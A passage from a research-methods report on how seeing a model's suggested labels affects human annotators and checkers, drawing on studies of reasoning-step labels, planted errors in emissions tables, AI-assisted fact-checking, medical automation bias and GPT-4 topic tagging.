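| Two people agree | 64% | 63.2% |
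| Model agrees with one person | 72% | 76.0% |
| Spans with a majority | 90% | 92% |
| Model agrees with the majority | 90% | 90.9% |

The real results are close to those in the hypothetical example, though other explanations could produce similar numbers. In practice, the model and a person sometimes make the same mistake, which would help explain why the model matched individuals slightly more often than in the example.

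Comparing 90.9% with 63.2% exaggerates the model's advantage, because the model is scored against a vote and each person against another fallible person. A fairer test would score each person against the other two annotators whenever those two agree. In the invented case, people would get 80% on that test, and the model would lead by 10 points instead of 26.

The majority figure also leaves out the 5 spans on which no label won a majority, which are probably among the hardest. The model matched the majority on 50 of the other 55. If the 5 omitted spans counted as failures, its score would be 83.3%. The sample is also small, and 50 out of 55 is compatible with a true rate from about 80% to 96%.

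Voting removes only the mistakes that annotators don't share. If the definitions lead all three people to label a plan as reasoning, the majority label will be wrong, and a model that makes the same mistake will score well. The five disagreements between GPT-5.6-sol and the majority all concerned the boundaries among reasoning, planning, verification and finalisation. On boundaries like these, the vote may discard a defensible reading from the person in the minority.

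The model's agreement with people also varied by annotator. It agreed with the three annotators on 67.9%, 76.7% and 83.3% of spans, so a research group that hired only one of them could have reported any of these figures.

### Types of error

Labelling an error's type is harder than labelling a step's function, because the labeller has to find the error first and several types can apply at once. In a separate study, Zhou and colleagues had two people and GPT-5.6-sol label errors using the same list of 17 codes, which cover faults such as a wrong inference, repetition without progress, ignoring what a tool returned and running out of budget. The researchers began with 60 traces recorded as failures and kept 42 after screening. Of the 18 they dropped, 6 had been wrongly recorded as failures, because they had reached a correct or equivalent answer.

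With 42 traces and 17 codes, each labeller made 714 yes-or-no decisions. The model agreed with people on 88.0% of them on average, and the two people agreed with each other on 86.8%. The kappas were much lower, at 0.538 and 0.472. The model's 88.0% agreement and kappa of 0.538 imply a chance agreement of about 74%, which is high because most codes don't apply to most traces.

F1 for the "yes" marks, which leaves out decisions where both labellers said "no", averaged 0.608 between the model and each annotator and was 0.548 between the two annotators. The model agreed much more with one annotator than with the other. Its F1 was 0.743 with the first, so it must have been about 0.47 with the second. It found only 55% of the errors that the second annotator had marked.

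The model's kappa with the two people is higher than their kappa with each other, but the 95% intervals overlap (0.470 to 0.602 for the model and 0.393 to 0.554 for the people), so the evidence is too weak to conclude that the model agrees better. The study suggests that the model agrees with the two people about as well as a third person would, though people don't agree very well on this task.

*PragReST* reports a similar result for errors in understanding implied meaning. GPT-4.1-mini read batches of wrong answers, proposed categories of error and merged them into five, such as taking words too literally or missing what the speaker wanted. Three people then applied these categories to 40 wrong answers. They agreed with one another on 83.8% of decisions (kappa 0.628) and with GPT-4.1-mini on 82.6% (0.614). Two of the three belonged to the project team. The third, an outsider, agreed with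 the model on 80.0% of decisions (0.557), somewhat below the average.

The larger or newer models did worse than GPT-4.1-mini on this test. GPT-4.1 agreed with people on 79.6% of decisions (kappa 0.586) and GPT-5.5 on 77.2% (kappa 0.548). GPT-4.1-mini had proposed the categories, which may have helped it apply them as intended. The order of the three models could also be partly luck, because the test used only 40 answers. A research group can't assume that the most capable model will agree most closely with its annotators.

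All these kappas are somewhat generous because they pool the decisions for different categories. If one type of error is very common, a labeller who always marks that type and no other will get a positive pooled kappa without reading anything. When *PragReST* instead averaged the kappas for each category, GPT-4.1-mini's score fell from 0.614 to 0.497. The same caution applies to the 17 codes, because GPT-5.6-sol marked a reasoning error in 83.2% of a larger sample of 2,857 incorrect attempts.

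Earlier models agreed with people much less on this kind of task. In *Liar, Liar, Logical Mire* (Mondorf and Plank, 2024), two students sorted the errors in 360 answers to logic puzzles into six categories, and their agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.70. GPT-4's agreement with people on individual answers was only "fair", which conventionally means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. Yet GPT-4's totals for the error types correlated with the human totals. A model can mislabel individual answers and still get the totals roughly right if its mistakes in opposite directions cancel out.

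Agreement on totals can also look closer than it is. Wang and colleagues used their labels to estimate how often one function follows another. Tables built from different models' labels differed by only about 1 percentage point per entry. But with 15 functions plus a start and an end, the average entry is about 6%, so 1 point is roughly a sixth of that.

### When people see the model's label

Two studies compared labels that people gave from scratch with labels they gave after seeing the model's. In one study, people agreed with the model more when they saw its labels, and in the other they agreed with it less.

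The increase comes from Lee and colleagues, who calculated F1 for the model's labels against two kinds of reference:

| | Labelled from scratch | Edited from the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | 31 | 30 |
| Subjects | maths, physics, chemistry | maths, science, debate topics |
| People per trace | two | one |
| Who divided the trace into steps | a person | mainly the model |
| F1, functions of steps | 0.865 | 0.909 |
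| F1, links between steps | 0.646 | 0.869 |

For functions, the distance from a perfect score falls by about a third. For links, it falls by nearly two-thirds.

Links probably gain more because the editor can easily overlook a missing one. Every step has a function label to check, but a missing link leaves nothing on the page, so the editor has to think of connecting the two steps. The annotators who worked from scratch had labelled 1,657 steps but 122,630 pairs of steps. An editor who considers only the links already drawn will leave out most of the missing links, which raises the model's score.

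An editor may also accept a label that seems acceptable, even if they would have chosen a different one when labelling from scratch. Lee and colleagues therefore describe their edited labels as acceptability judgements. For example, one of their annotators labelled the sentence about the midpoint formula as reasoning and the other labelled it as planning, but either might have accepted the other's label if the model had proposed it. F1 would then rise even though nobody had missed an error or changed their mind. Lee and colleagues expect that labelling from scratch would give lower scores.

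People who see a model's labels still reject some of them. In the same project, a model flagged 153 steps in 50 traces as logical errors. A manual check found that 61.4% were errors, 19.0% were errors to some extent and 19.6% were not errors. No one labelled these steps without seeing the flags, so it is unclear how many the checkers would have called errors on their own.

The decrease comes from the second half of Zhou and colleagues' study of step functions. The same three people labelled another 60 spans, this time with a suggested label in view that they could accept or replace:

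| | Label hidden | Label visible |
|---|---|---|
| Model with individual people | 76.0% | 67.2% |
| Model with the majority | 90.9% | 73.2% |
| People with one another | 63.2% | 67.7% |

People agreed with the model less often on the spans where they saw suggestions, but this doesn't show that the suggestions lowered agreement. The two columns describe different spans, which may not have been equally hard for the model. If people would have agreed with the model on only 55% of the second set without suggestions, the suggestions would have raised agreement by 12 points, and the table would look the same.

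People agreed with one another slightly more when they could see the suggestions. The suggestions may have pulled them towards the same labels, or these spans may have been clearer to people but harder for the model. Practice may also have helped if the annotators did one set before the other. Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the suggestions shown to annotators came from the same model run as the labels they later compared. They report the two sets separately and draw no conclusion about the effect of the suggestions.

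The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. In both, the material changed along with whether people could see the model's label. In Lee and colleagues' project, the number of people and the way of dividing the trace changed too. Neither result can show whether seeing the model's label makes people more likely to agree with it, or by how much.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a fair comparison, though it studied emotions instead of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 labelled Polish texts for 24 qualities, such as whether a text is sad, ironic or inspiring. Two annotators first corrected the labels for 40 texts. They agreed with each other and with the model on 70% to 80% of decisions. The same two people then labelled without seeing the model's labels. Agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer than correcting.

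Langner and colleagues decided that the small difference in agreement did not justify the extra time for blind labelling, and had the annotators correct the model's labels for another 160 texts. The time saving may be understated, because the annotators had already practised on 40 texts before the blind round. But the paper doesn't report a figure for blind agreement or whether the blind round used the same texts. If the texts were the same, the annotators may have remembered some of the labels they had just seen, which would make the blind labels more like the model's. The annotators also relied on intuition, without definitions of the emotions, so the result may not apply to reasoning labels with detailed rules.

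### Isolating the effect of the suggestion

A study that wanted to measure the effect of seeing the label would keep everything else the same:

1. The researchers choose one set of spans and store the model's label for each before anyone starts.
2. For each span, they randomly decide which annotators see the stored label. Everyone sees it on about half of their spans, in mixed order.
3. They compare agreement with the model on the same spans, with and without the label in view.
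4. People who never see any suggestions separately decide on the right label for each span.

Randomisation makes it unlikely that the visible labels appear mostly on the hard spans or go mostly to the more trusting annotators. Mixing the order spreads the effect of practice over both conditions. Researchers have run a randomised study of suggestions on subjective themes, and Berzak and colleagues randomly assigned the roles of labeller and reviewer when they tested parsers.

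The study would also have to be larger than the existing ones. Zhou and colleagues had 176 human judgements with the labels hidden and 174 with them visible. A study that used different spans in each condition would need roughly 400 independent judgements per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as theirs, from 76.0% to 67.2%. Three judgements of the same span are not independent, so it would need more than 400. Using the same spans in both conditions would reduce the number needed.

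The fourth step is necessary because agreement with the model can rise through better labels or through errors copied from the model. Suppose the model is right on 80 of 100 spans. Without suggestions, an annotator gives the model's label on 64 of the 80 spans where it is right and on 4 of the 20 where it is wrong, so agreement is 68%. With suggestions, the numbers are 74 and 10, and agreement is 84%. Of the 16 additional matches, 10 are improvements, where the suggestion led the annotator to the right label, and 6 are new errors copied from the model. Agreement would have risen by the same amount if all 16 were improvements.

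## How often do checkers miss a wrong label?

Researchers can plant wrong labels to measure how often checkers accept them. Beck and colleagues did this with tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, and their participants accepted roughly a third of the wrong suggestions. The rate depended much more on the kind of error than on pay or early experience of the AI.

### Planted errors in emissions tables

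The 2,784 participants, all US residents recruited through the online platform Prolific, each checked ten tables. Each table came with a sentence such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", which they marked as correct or incorrect. (Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's supply chain, excluding those from the energy it buys.) The researchers, not an AI, wrote these suggestions, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

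Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things:

- Half of the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95 for the task, by finishing among the most accurate 10%.

Because the first three tables were part of the experiment's design, only the other seven counted towards the results. Four of those seven had a wrong suggestion. How often people caught an error depended on its type:

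| Error in the suggestion | Caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 82% |
| Value from the wrong year or scope | about 77% |
| Value that breaks the definitions | 31% |

If the four wrong suggestions were a wrong digit, a wrong year, a wrong scope and a broken definition, participants accepted 33% of them on average.

To catch a wrong digit, participants only had to compare the suggestion with the table. To catch a value from the wrong year or scope, they had to check the row and column headings. The last type of error was harder to catch because the number was in the table, and participants had to decide whether it met the definitions. For example, a valid figure had to cover the whole company and be an amount in tonnes, not a percentage. These rules appeared at the bottom of every screen.

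Errors in reasoning labels are often of this last type. In the ticket trace, the model's reason for choosing step 4 was true, and the label was wrong only because it must mark the earliest false claim. A checker who compares the label with the trace, the way they would check a digit, will find nothing wrong.

Participants, however, looked up single numbers in tables, with no chain of steps to follow, so 31% doesn't estimate how often people catch wrong reasoning labels. The figure may also rest on a single table. Beck and colleagues mention two tables with unusually low accuracy, from the airline JetBlue and the technology company BlackBerry. The BlackBerry suggestion was right, so the JetBlue table was probably the one with the broken definition, and something else about that table may have confused people.

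The AI's suggestion for the BlackBerry table was right, but 79% of participants rejected it. To see that it was right, they needed to know that companies can calculate Scope 2 emissions in two ways, from the contracts they hold or from the local electricity grid. Anyone who simply trusted the AI would have got this table right. Most participants evidently didn't defer to it, but they lacked the knowledge to judge its answer.

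### Effort, pay and attitudes

Participants who had to supply the right value let more wrong suggestions stand, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher than the other participants' (68% against 66%), a gap that chance alone would produce about 3% of the time. The requirement made no significant difference to accuracy in a regression that controlled for demographics, attitudes to AI and working time.

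Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, his dissertation, printed an earlier version of this regression with all its coefficients. For the model's baseline group, who had no bonus and saw right suggestions on the first three tables, the coefficients imply these rates:

| | Value not required | Value required |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions rejected | 37% | 32% |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 32% | 34% |

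Only the change in the first row is statistically significant. The requirement clearly reduced overcorrection, and the evidence that it increased undercorrection is weaker.

The abstract sounds more alarming. Beck and colleagues write in it that the requirement "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions, but they don't mention that people also rejected fewer right suggestions, or that accuracy did not fall. The abstract of the final version, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, is worded differently but omits the same facts. Fewer corrections do harm only to the extent that the missing corrections were justified, but a reader of either abstract could easily conclude that asking for the right value produces worse labels.

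The obvious explanation for the fall is that participants were saving effort, since accepting a suggestion took one click and rejecting it meant finding another number. Looking for a better number may also have shown some participants that the value they doubted was right, which would explain why overcorrection changed more than undercorrection.

People building a reasoning dataset usually need a correct label to replace each one that a checker rejects. A checker who rejects "step 4" may have to reread the whole trace to find that the correct label is "step 3". Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the suggested labels and another correct the rejected ones, so that the first group has no reason to accept a label just to avoid the work of correcting it.

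The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, undercorrection or overcorrection. It may have been too small, participants may have doubted they could reach the top 10%, or they may already have been trying their best. In the dissertation's regression, people who were offered the bonus and also had to supply the right value made even fewer corrections than the separate effects of the two conditions would predict. Beck calls this result difficult to interpret, because a reward for accuracy should have made the extra work more worthwhile.

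Participants who began with three wrong suggestions were also about as likely to accept the later ones as those who began with three right ones. They may have judged each table afresh, or arrived with firm opinions about AI. Some probably didn't notice the early errors, so they wouldn't have formed a bad first impression.

Checkers who viewed AI more favourably accepted more wrong suggestions. Beck and colleagues surveyed people about AI and automation a week before the task, and 1,230 of them went on to check the tables. In the dissertation's regression, a favourable attitude (at or above the median) raises the baseline group's undercorrection rate from 32% to 39% and lowers its accuracy from 65% to 63%. More than half of the participants never took the survey, and they behaved much like the people with favourable attitudes.

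Beck and colleagues describe attitudes towards AI as the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographic factors. The dissertation's figures don't support that ranking, since the largest coefficients for ethnicity and working time are both bigger than the one for attitudes. The published regression divides attitudes into four groups instead of two, so it may show a larger difference between the extremes. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so people sceptical of AI may be better checkers for other reasons, such as reading more carefully.

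The fastest quarter of the baseline group accepted 32% of wrong suggestions, compared with an implied rate of about 20% for each of the slower quarters. Slowing down beyond a moderate pace made little difference. The time spent on a single screen would not have helped anyone find the errors afterwards, because participants averaged 54 seconds on wrong suggestions and 55 on right ones.

### Errors that people would make without a suggestion

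Beck and colleagues had no group that read the tables without suggestions. Someone who accepted a wrong value might have chosen the same value without the suggestion, so the experiment doesn't show which mistakes the suggestions caused.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, included such a group. Participants judged whether single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's AI model, were factually accurate. The reference label for each sentence was the majority judgement of three raters trained in fact-checking. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker from Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall judgement. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that reached the most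 common judgement.

The main comparison covers 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them. One group of raters worked without its help, and nine other groups each saw different parts of its output. There were about 72 people in each group, and nobody took part in more than one. These three groups show the main pattern:

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
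|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and judgement | 86% | about 45% |

Jain and colleagues don't state the 45% in their text, but it follows from the group's overall accuracy of 69.8%. Seeing the AI's reasoning and judgement raised raters' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when the AI was wrong. With search results and quotations alone, their accuracy rose 8 points when the AI was right and did not fall when it was wrong. The quotations may have been useful even where the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them.

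The scoring allowed only two answers, accurate or inaccurate, so raters who were wrong when the AI was wrong had nearly always given the same answer as the AI. The exceptions were raters who said they couldn't assess a sentence, which also counted as wrong. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement were wrong on about 55% of these sentences, compared with 38.5% for raters who saw neither. About 70% of the first group's errors would therefore probably have occurred without any suggestion, and the AI's output caused the rest. An undercorrection rate counts both kinds of error, so it measures how many errors remain but overstates how much the suggestion misled people.

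Jain and colleagues define over-reliance as doing worse with the AI's help than without it on items that the AI got wrong. Three combinations produced a statistically significant loss:

- evidence, reasoning and judgement
- evidence, reasoning, judgement and confidence
- judgement and confidence

Neither the judgement alone nor any version without a judgement did. Jain and colleagues conclude that people over-rely on an AI's judgement when something else accompanies it.

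The line between significant and non-significant losses is less clear than this suggests. The estimated loss for judgement with confidence was 0.356 on the regression's scale, just large enough to be significant, but the largest non-significant loss was nearly the same, at 0.343. The evidence is firmer that the loss was about twice as large when raters saw the reasoning and the judgement together, at 0.768 without the confidence score and 0.636 with it. Many projects show checkers this combination of a label and the model's reason for it.

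The loss occurred even though raters were told in the instructions that the AI could make mistakes and reminded on screen that its output might be misleading. A confidence score didn't prevent the loss either, although the score was low for all of these sentences and was a fairly accurate guide to the AI's errors.

In another version, raters saw two outputs that argued for opposite judgements. They did not over-rely on either, but they did not benefit when the AI was right. The text was twice as long as in any other version, so many raters may have ignored it.

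With practice, raters from the same pool improved, and in a later round their unassisted accuracy on the 280 sentences was 74.1%, up from 67.3%. Evidence no longer helped them, and accuracy fell to 70.0% among those who saw everything, including the AI's judgement and confidence. The AI had not changed, but the raters were now more accurate on their own, so following it was more likely to lower their accuracy.

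### Why wrong labels get through

Checker B, who accepted "step 4" for the ticket trace, could have done so for several reasons. He may have wanted to avoid rereading the first three steps. He may have started at step 4 and never moved far from it, or assumed that the model was probably right. Or he may not have understood that the label should mark the earliest error. These explanations lead to different predictions:

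| Explanation | When checkers should miss more errors |
|---|---|
| Saving effort | Rejecting or verifying a label takes more work, and accuracy earns nothing extra |
| Anchoring | They see a label before forming their own view, whoever proposed it |
| Automation bias | They believe that a machine proposed the label |
| Missing knowledge | The item needs knowledge that they lack, even if they see no label |

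The evidence for effort as an explanation is mixed. As the theory predicts, people in the emissions experiment made fewer corrections when each one required more work, and the fastest quarter missed the most errors. The theory also predicts that more pay should help. Jain and colleagues offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay, much larger than the one Beck and colleagues offered, for judging at least 80% of sentences correctly. Among raters without the AI's help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61.4% to 67.1%. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and judgement still did significantly worse on those sentences than unassisted raters with the same bonus. The bonus apparently made people more careful when they worked alone but did not keep the AI's mistakes from misleading them.

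Every form of AI assistance made those raters slower, so they weren't using it to finish sooner. But they may still have avoided harder work by spending the extra time reading the AI's output instead of checking it.

To tell anchoring from automation bias, researchers have to keep the suggestion the same and change only its supposed source. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, did this with 1,339 Greek schoolteachers. Each teacher saw one student exercise with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI, and then gave their own grade. A checklist marked each of the student's five answers as right or wrong. The proposed grade was three points too low in the harsh version, where four answers were right and the fair grade was 8, and three points too high in the lenient version, where one was right and the fair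 grade was 2.

The teachers' own grades were still some way from the fair grade:

| Proposed grade | Average distance, "colleague" | Average distance, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Missing knowledge can't easily explain these distances, since teachers only had to count the right answers. Anchoring could explain them, because the grades stayed well short of a full correction even when the proposal supposedly came from a colleague. But no teachers graded the exercise without a proposed grade, so it's possible that some had their own reasons for giving a student with one right answer more than 2.

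Automation bias appears only in the first row. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, a harsh grade from an AI left a gap 0.30 points larger than the same grade from a colleague, an increase of 22%. For lenient grades, the source made no significant difference. If checkers of reasoning behave similarly, they may defer to a model more when it wrongly marks a step as an error than when it wrongly marks one as correct. But grading a single exercise is a different task, so the finding may not apply to them.

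Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' belief that a harsh AI was competent. This is hard to accept because, in their own data, teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both versions, and these ratings were collected after the grading. The finding that the AI's grade had more influence is much better supported than this explanation, because it rests on random assignment.

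Other results suggest that automation bias is real but limited. In the emissions experiment, people who liked AI accepted more of its errors, yet most participants rejected the correct suggestion for BlackBerry. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more suspicious. Among the teachers, the effect of the AI label was clearest for those who were under 51, had a higher degree or felt confident with technology. The differences from other teachers were uncertain, but the results give no reason to expect people familiar with technology to be better checkers.

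If checkers anchor on the AI's suggestion, those who answer before seeing it should also be harder to mislead. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of medical second opinions, cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with an AI's help than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. That average result doesn't show whether answering first made doctors harder to mislead. Testing that would mean comparing the two orders on cases where the AI was wrong.

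Checkers' lack of knowledge explains more of the errors than the other theories might suggest. It accounts for the low catch rate on broken definitions, the mass rejection of the BlackBerry value and the 38.5% of sentences that raters misjudged without seeing the AI's output. It also fits the failure of the bonus in the emissions experiment, because a bonus can't make people use a distinction they don't know. The remedy in such cases is training or a different checker. More scepticism would do little good, because sceptical checkers who don't understand the rule will reject right labels as well as wrong ones.

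*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes evidence that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. If a checker can't tell whether a proof step is valid, the model's label may be the best information she has. Accepting it can be reasonable, but her acceptance then adds almost no evidence that the label is right.

### Expert checkers

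Experts should be less likely to lack the knowledge they need. The most direct tests come from medicine, though the doctors in these studies were making diagnoses, not checking labels. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they look. A supposed AI suggested a rating for each. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

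| Radiologists' experience | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With right suggestions, the three groups performed almost equally well, so a project that looked only at those cases would have seen little benefit from experience. With wrong suggestions, the most experienced group was more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but still misread over half of the mammograms. Like a plain undercorrection rate, these figures exaggerate the harm because they don't include readings without a suggestion, and some of the 12 mammograms may have been difficult anyway.

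Other studies used fairer comparisons. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes an experiment with 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice from an AI pushed accuracy below the level people reached without it. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* compared doctors who received some erroneous advice from a language model with doctors who received error-free advice. All had AI training and could choose whether to consult the model. According to AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter, the erroneous advice lowered diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, from 84.9% in the error-free group.

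Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of a patient before the consultation. The researchers trained a classifier to tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who had received nothing. It did little better than guessing, so the doctors probably weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale. But the researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show how many wrong assessments the doctors would have caught.

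None of these experiments tested labels for reasoning steps, and the rates vary widely. In the emissions study alone, they range from 18% for a wrong digit to 69% for a broken definition. A group could estimate its own rate by planting wrong labels among the model's real ones. Beck and colleagues recommend scattering such items throughout a task to see whether people notice them. If checkers accepted 16 of 50 planted errors, the undercorrection rate would be 32%, with a plausible range of about 21% to 46%. The planted errors would have to resemble the model's own. Checkers would quickly notice a label that points to step 9 of a five-step trace, but they might still miss one that wrongly points to step 4.

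## What happens when there is no single right answer?

Researchers can plant wrong labels only where everyone agrees the labels are wrong. If one careful reader scores the ticket trace 0.2 for how convincing it is and another scores it 0.7, a suggested score of 0.4 is neither right nor wrong, so nobody can calculate an undercorrection rate. Researchers can still measure whether suggestions change the labels people give. On subjective tasks, suggestions often do, sometimes enough to change the conclusions someone would draw from the data. Whether this does harm depends on whether the variation that suggestions remove was worth keeping, and researchers disagree about that.

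### Tagging conversations with themes

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had crowdworkers tag conversation excerpts by theme. Most of the material came from small-group discussions in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. Community workers had drawn up a list of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" and "Getting back to normal" as reasons for health decisions. Five people tagged each of 200 excerpts with every theme they thought applied.

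GPT-4 had tagged the same excerpts. Some crowdworkers saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's tags displayed as text, as text marked as coming from an AI, or already highlighted in the answer form.

Each person worked under only one condition, and every condition used the same 200 excerpts. Using the same excerpts avoids the problem with the comparisons by Lee and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues, where the material changed along with the suggestions. The results below come from the preprint, which reports 410 annotators, although the published abstract reports 350.

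Schroeder and colleagues calculated the share of GPT-4's tags that the crowd also gave, under three definitions of "the crowd":

| GPT-4's tags also given by | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| at least three of five people | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| at least four of five | 24% | 56% to 65% |
| all five | 8% | 28% to 38% |

The ranges cover the three formats for showing the tags, and the 38% is for tags highlighted in advance. At the three-of-five threshold, the formats differed by only 6 points, so telling people that the tags came from an AI cannot have made a large difference. This result fits anchoring better than automation bias, although people who saw unattributed tags may have guessed that an AI produced them.

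GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the majority labels of people who had seen no suggestions, and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its tags as text. Its tags were the same both times, so the increase came entirely from the change in reference labels. Scores tend to rise this way when a model helps produce the labels used to test it. Llama 3.1, an open model, went from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same way. Llama scored 0.62 against GPT-4's tags, higher than either model scored against the unassisted crowd. The two models apparently applied some themes in a way that the crowd did not, so replacing one model's suggestions with the other's would not necessarily remove the bias.

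The effect varied between themes. GPT-4's F1 was 0.81 with either reference for "Discussion of post-pandemic future", but rose from 0.20 to 0.76 for "Health Education & Support". Schroeder and colleagues suggest that when people and the model initially disagree this much, they may be using different concepts. The assisted labels would then measure something closer to the model's concept under the same name.

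One theme changed enough to alter a finding. Without suggestions, the majority tagged only 4 excerpts with "Basing decisions on data", the least common of the three personal motives on the list. Among people who saw GPT-4's tags as text, the number was 19, tying it for second place. A health department using the first set of labels would conclude that hardly anyone in these conversations cited evidence as a reason for their decision, while one using the second set might plan a campaign around data.

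The experiment doesn't show that the second set is wrong. People who have to keep 20 themes in mind will overlook some, and a suggestion can remind them. A speaker who says she read studies about heart problems before refusing the vaccine fits the definition of "Basing decisions on data", and a crowdworker might agree once somebody pointed it out. Others might accept the tag only because it was suggested. Both responses raise the count, and without an independent standard nobody can tell how much each contributed. The community workers had labelled quotes from these conversations, so a comparison with their labels might have helped.

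The crowdworkers seem to have kept reading. Each answered two test questions on which almost everyone in an earlier exercise had agreed. They failed 11.6% of these questions, with no significant difference between conditions. But these questions were easy, so the result is weak evidence of how people handled excerpts that were open to interpretation.

The suggestions didn't save time. People spent 54 seconds on an excerpt without them, 66 seconds when the tags were highlighted in advance and 78 or 79 seconds when they appeared as text. However, people who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were, which may explain some or all of the difference. They were more confident in their answers and felt they understood the community better.

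### How voting magnifies a nudge

A majority vote can turn a moderate influence on individuals into a large change in the final labels. Suppose that each of five people gives a label with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that at least three of them give it is

$$10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

If *p* is 0.4, a majority gives the label 32% of the time. If a suggestion raises *p* to 0.7, a majority gives it 84% of the time. A 30-point increase in each person's probability of giving the label therefore raises the majority's probability by 52 points.

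Adding voters makes this worse. With eleven people, the same nudge takes the majority from 25% to 92%. Voting removes only mistakes that annotators don't share, whereas a suggestion that everyone sees pushes all votes in the same direction.

Suggestions change majority labels most on items where people were already split, and subjective tasks have many such items. Around *p* = 0.5, each additional percentage point of individual support adds almost two percentage points to the chance of a majority. By contrast, raising *p* from 0.1 to 0.2 increases that chance only from 1% to 6%.

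If GPT-4's tags had all been equally likely to attract a vote, the 40% majority rate would imply that each crowdworker voted for any given tag with a probability *p* of about 0.45, and all five would have agreed on only 2% of the tags. They agreed on 8%, so some tags must have been obvious to nearly everyone while others appealed to almost nobody. The typical crowdworker's behaviour probably changed less than the jump from 40% to over 80% suggests, but we can't work out the exact amount from the majority figures.

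### Experts and topic lists

Specialists might be harder to influence than crowdworkers, who have little stake in the material. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had four international policy experts analyse transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India.

The experts first decided which topics the interviews covered. Two of them read the transcripts unaided and combined their findings into a list of 27 topics. The other two also had a list of 22 topics from GPT-4, and they finished with 12, mostly by grouping or deleting GPT-4's topics. The lists differ in length partly because the unaided pair kept every topic that either of them had found, which was 14 for one and 21 for the other, with 8 in common. The assisted pair had 14 and 12, with 6 in common, so they had 20 distinct topics between them, but their final list had 12.

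The topics missing from GPT-4's list are a better sign of its influence. All four experts met to agree on a final list of 20 topics, and 5 of those had no counterpart among GPT-4's suggestions: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Most of these came up rarely, but the experts insisted on including policing and surveillance. A reader who had only edited GPT-4's list could easily have missed it.

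In the next stage, the experts assigned the 20 final topics to the paragraphs of new transcripts. Each of them worked on one transcript without help and on another with GPT-4's assignments already marked. Their average kappa with GPT-4 was 0.439 without the suggestions and 0.715 with them. The individual results, with speed in words per minute, were:

| Expert | Kappa, unaided | Kappa, assisted | Speed, unaided | Speed, assisted |
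|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.502 | 0.689 | 110 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.366 | 0.707 | 92 | 215 |
| 3 | 0.596 | 0.622 | 87 | 330 |
| 4 | 0.290 | 0.844 | 251 | 208 |

All four experts agreed with GPT-4 more when they saw its assignments, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored them. They report a very small p-value, but they calculated it by counting each of the 176 paragraphs per condition as separate evidence, when only four people took part. The increase across all four experts is more persuasive. The size of the effect is uncertain because each expert's two transcripts were different and the increases range from 0.03 to 0.55.

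Choi and colleagues also report that suggestions raised the average speed from 96 to 225 words a minute, an increase of 134%. These averages leave out expert 4, whom other people kept interrupting. With all four experts included, the average rose from 135 to 221, an increase of 64%. The researchers associate faster work with closer agreement, but their table only weakly supports this. Expert 3 had the largest gain in speed but agreed with GPT-4 hardly more than before.

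### Warning people about anchoring

An obvious remedy is to warn people of the danger. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) repeated the two-stage design with six analysts and 23 improvement plans written by school principals in Missouri. They added a condition in which analysts saw the model's suggestions and were explicitly told to be sceptical of them because of anchoring.

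When the analysts assigned topics to the plans, the results were as follows:

| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
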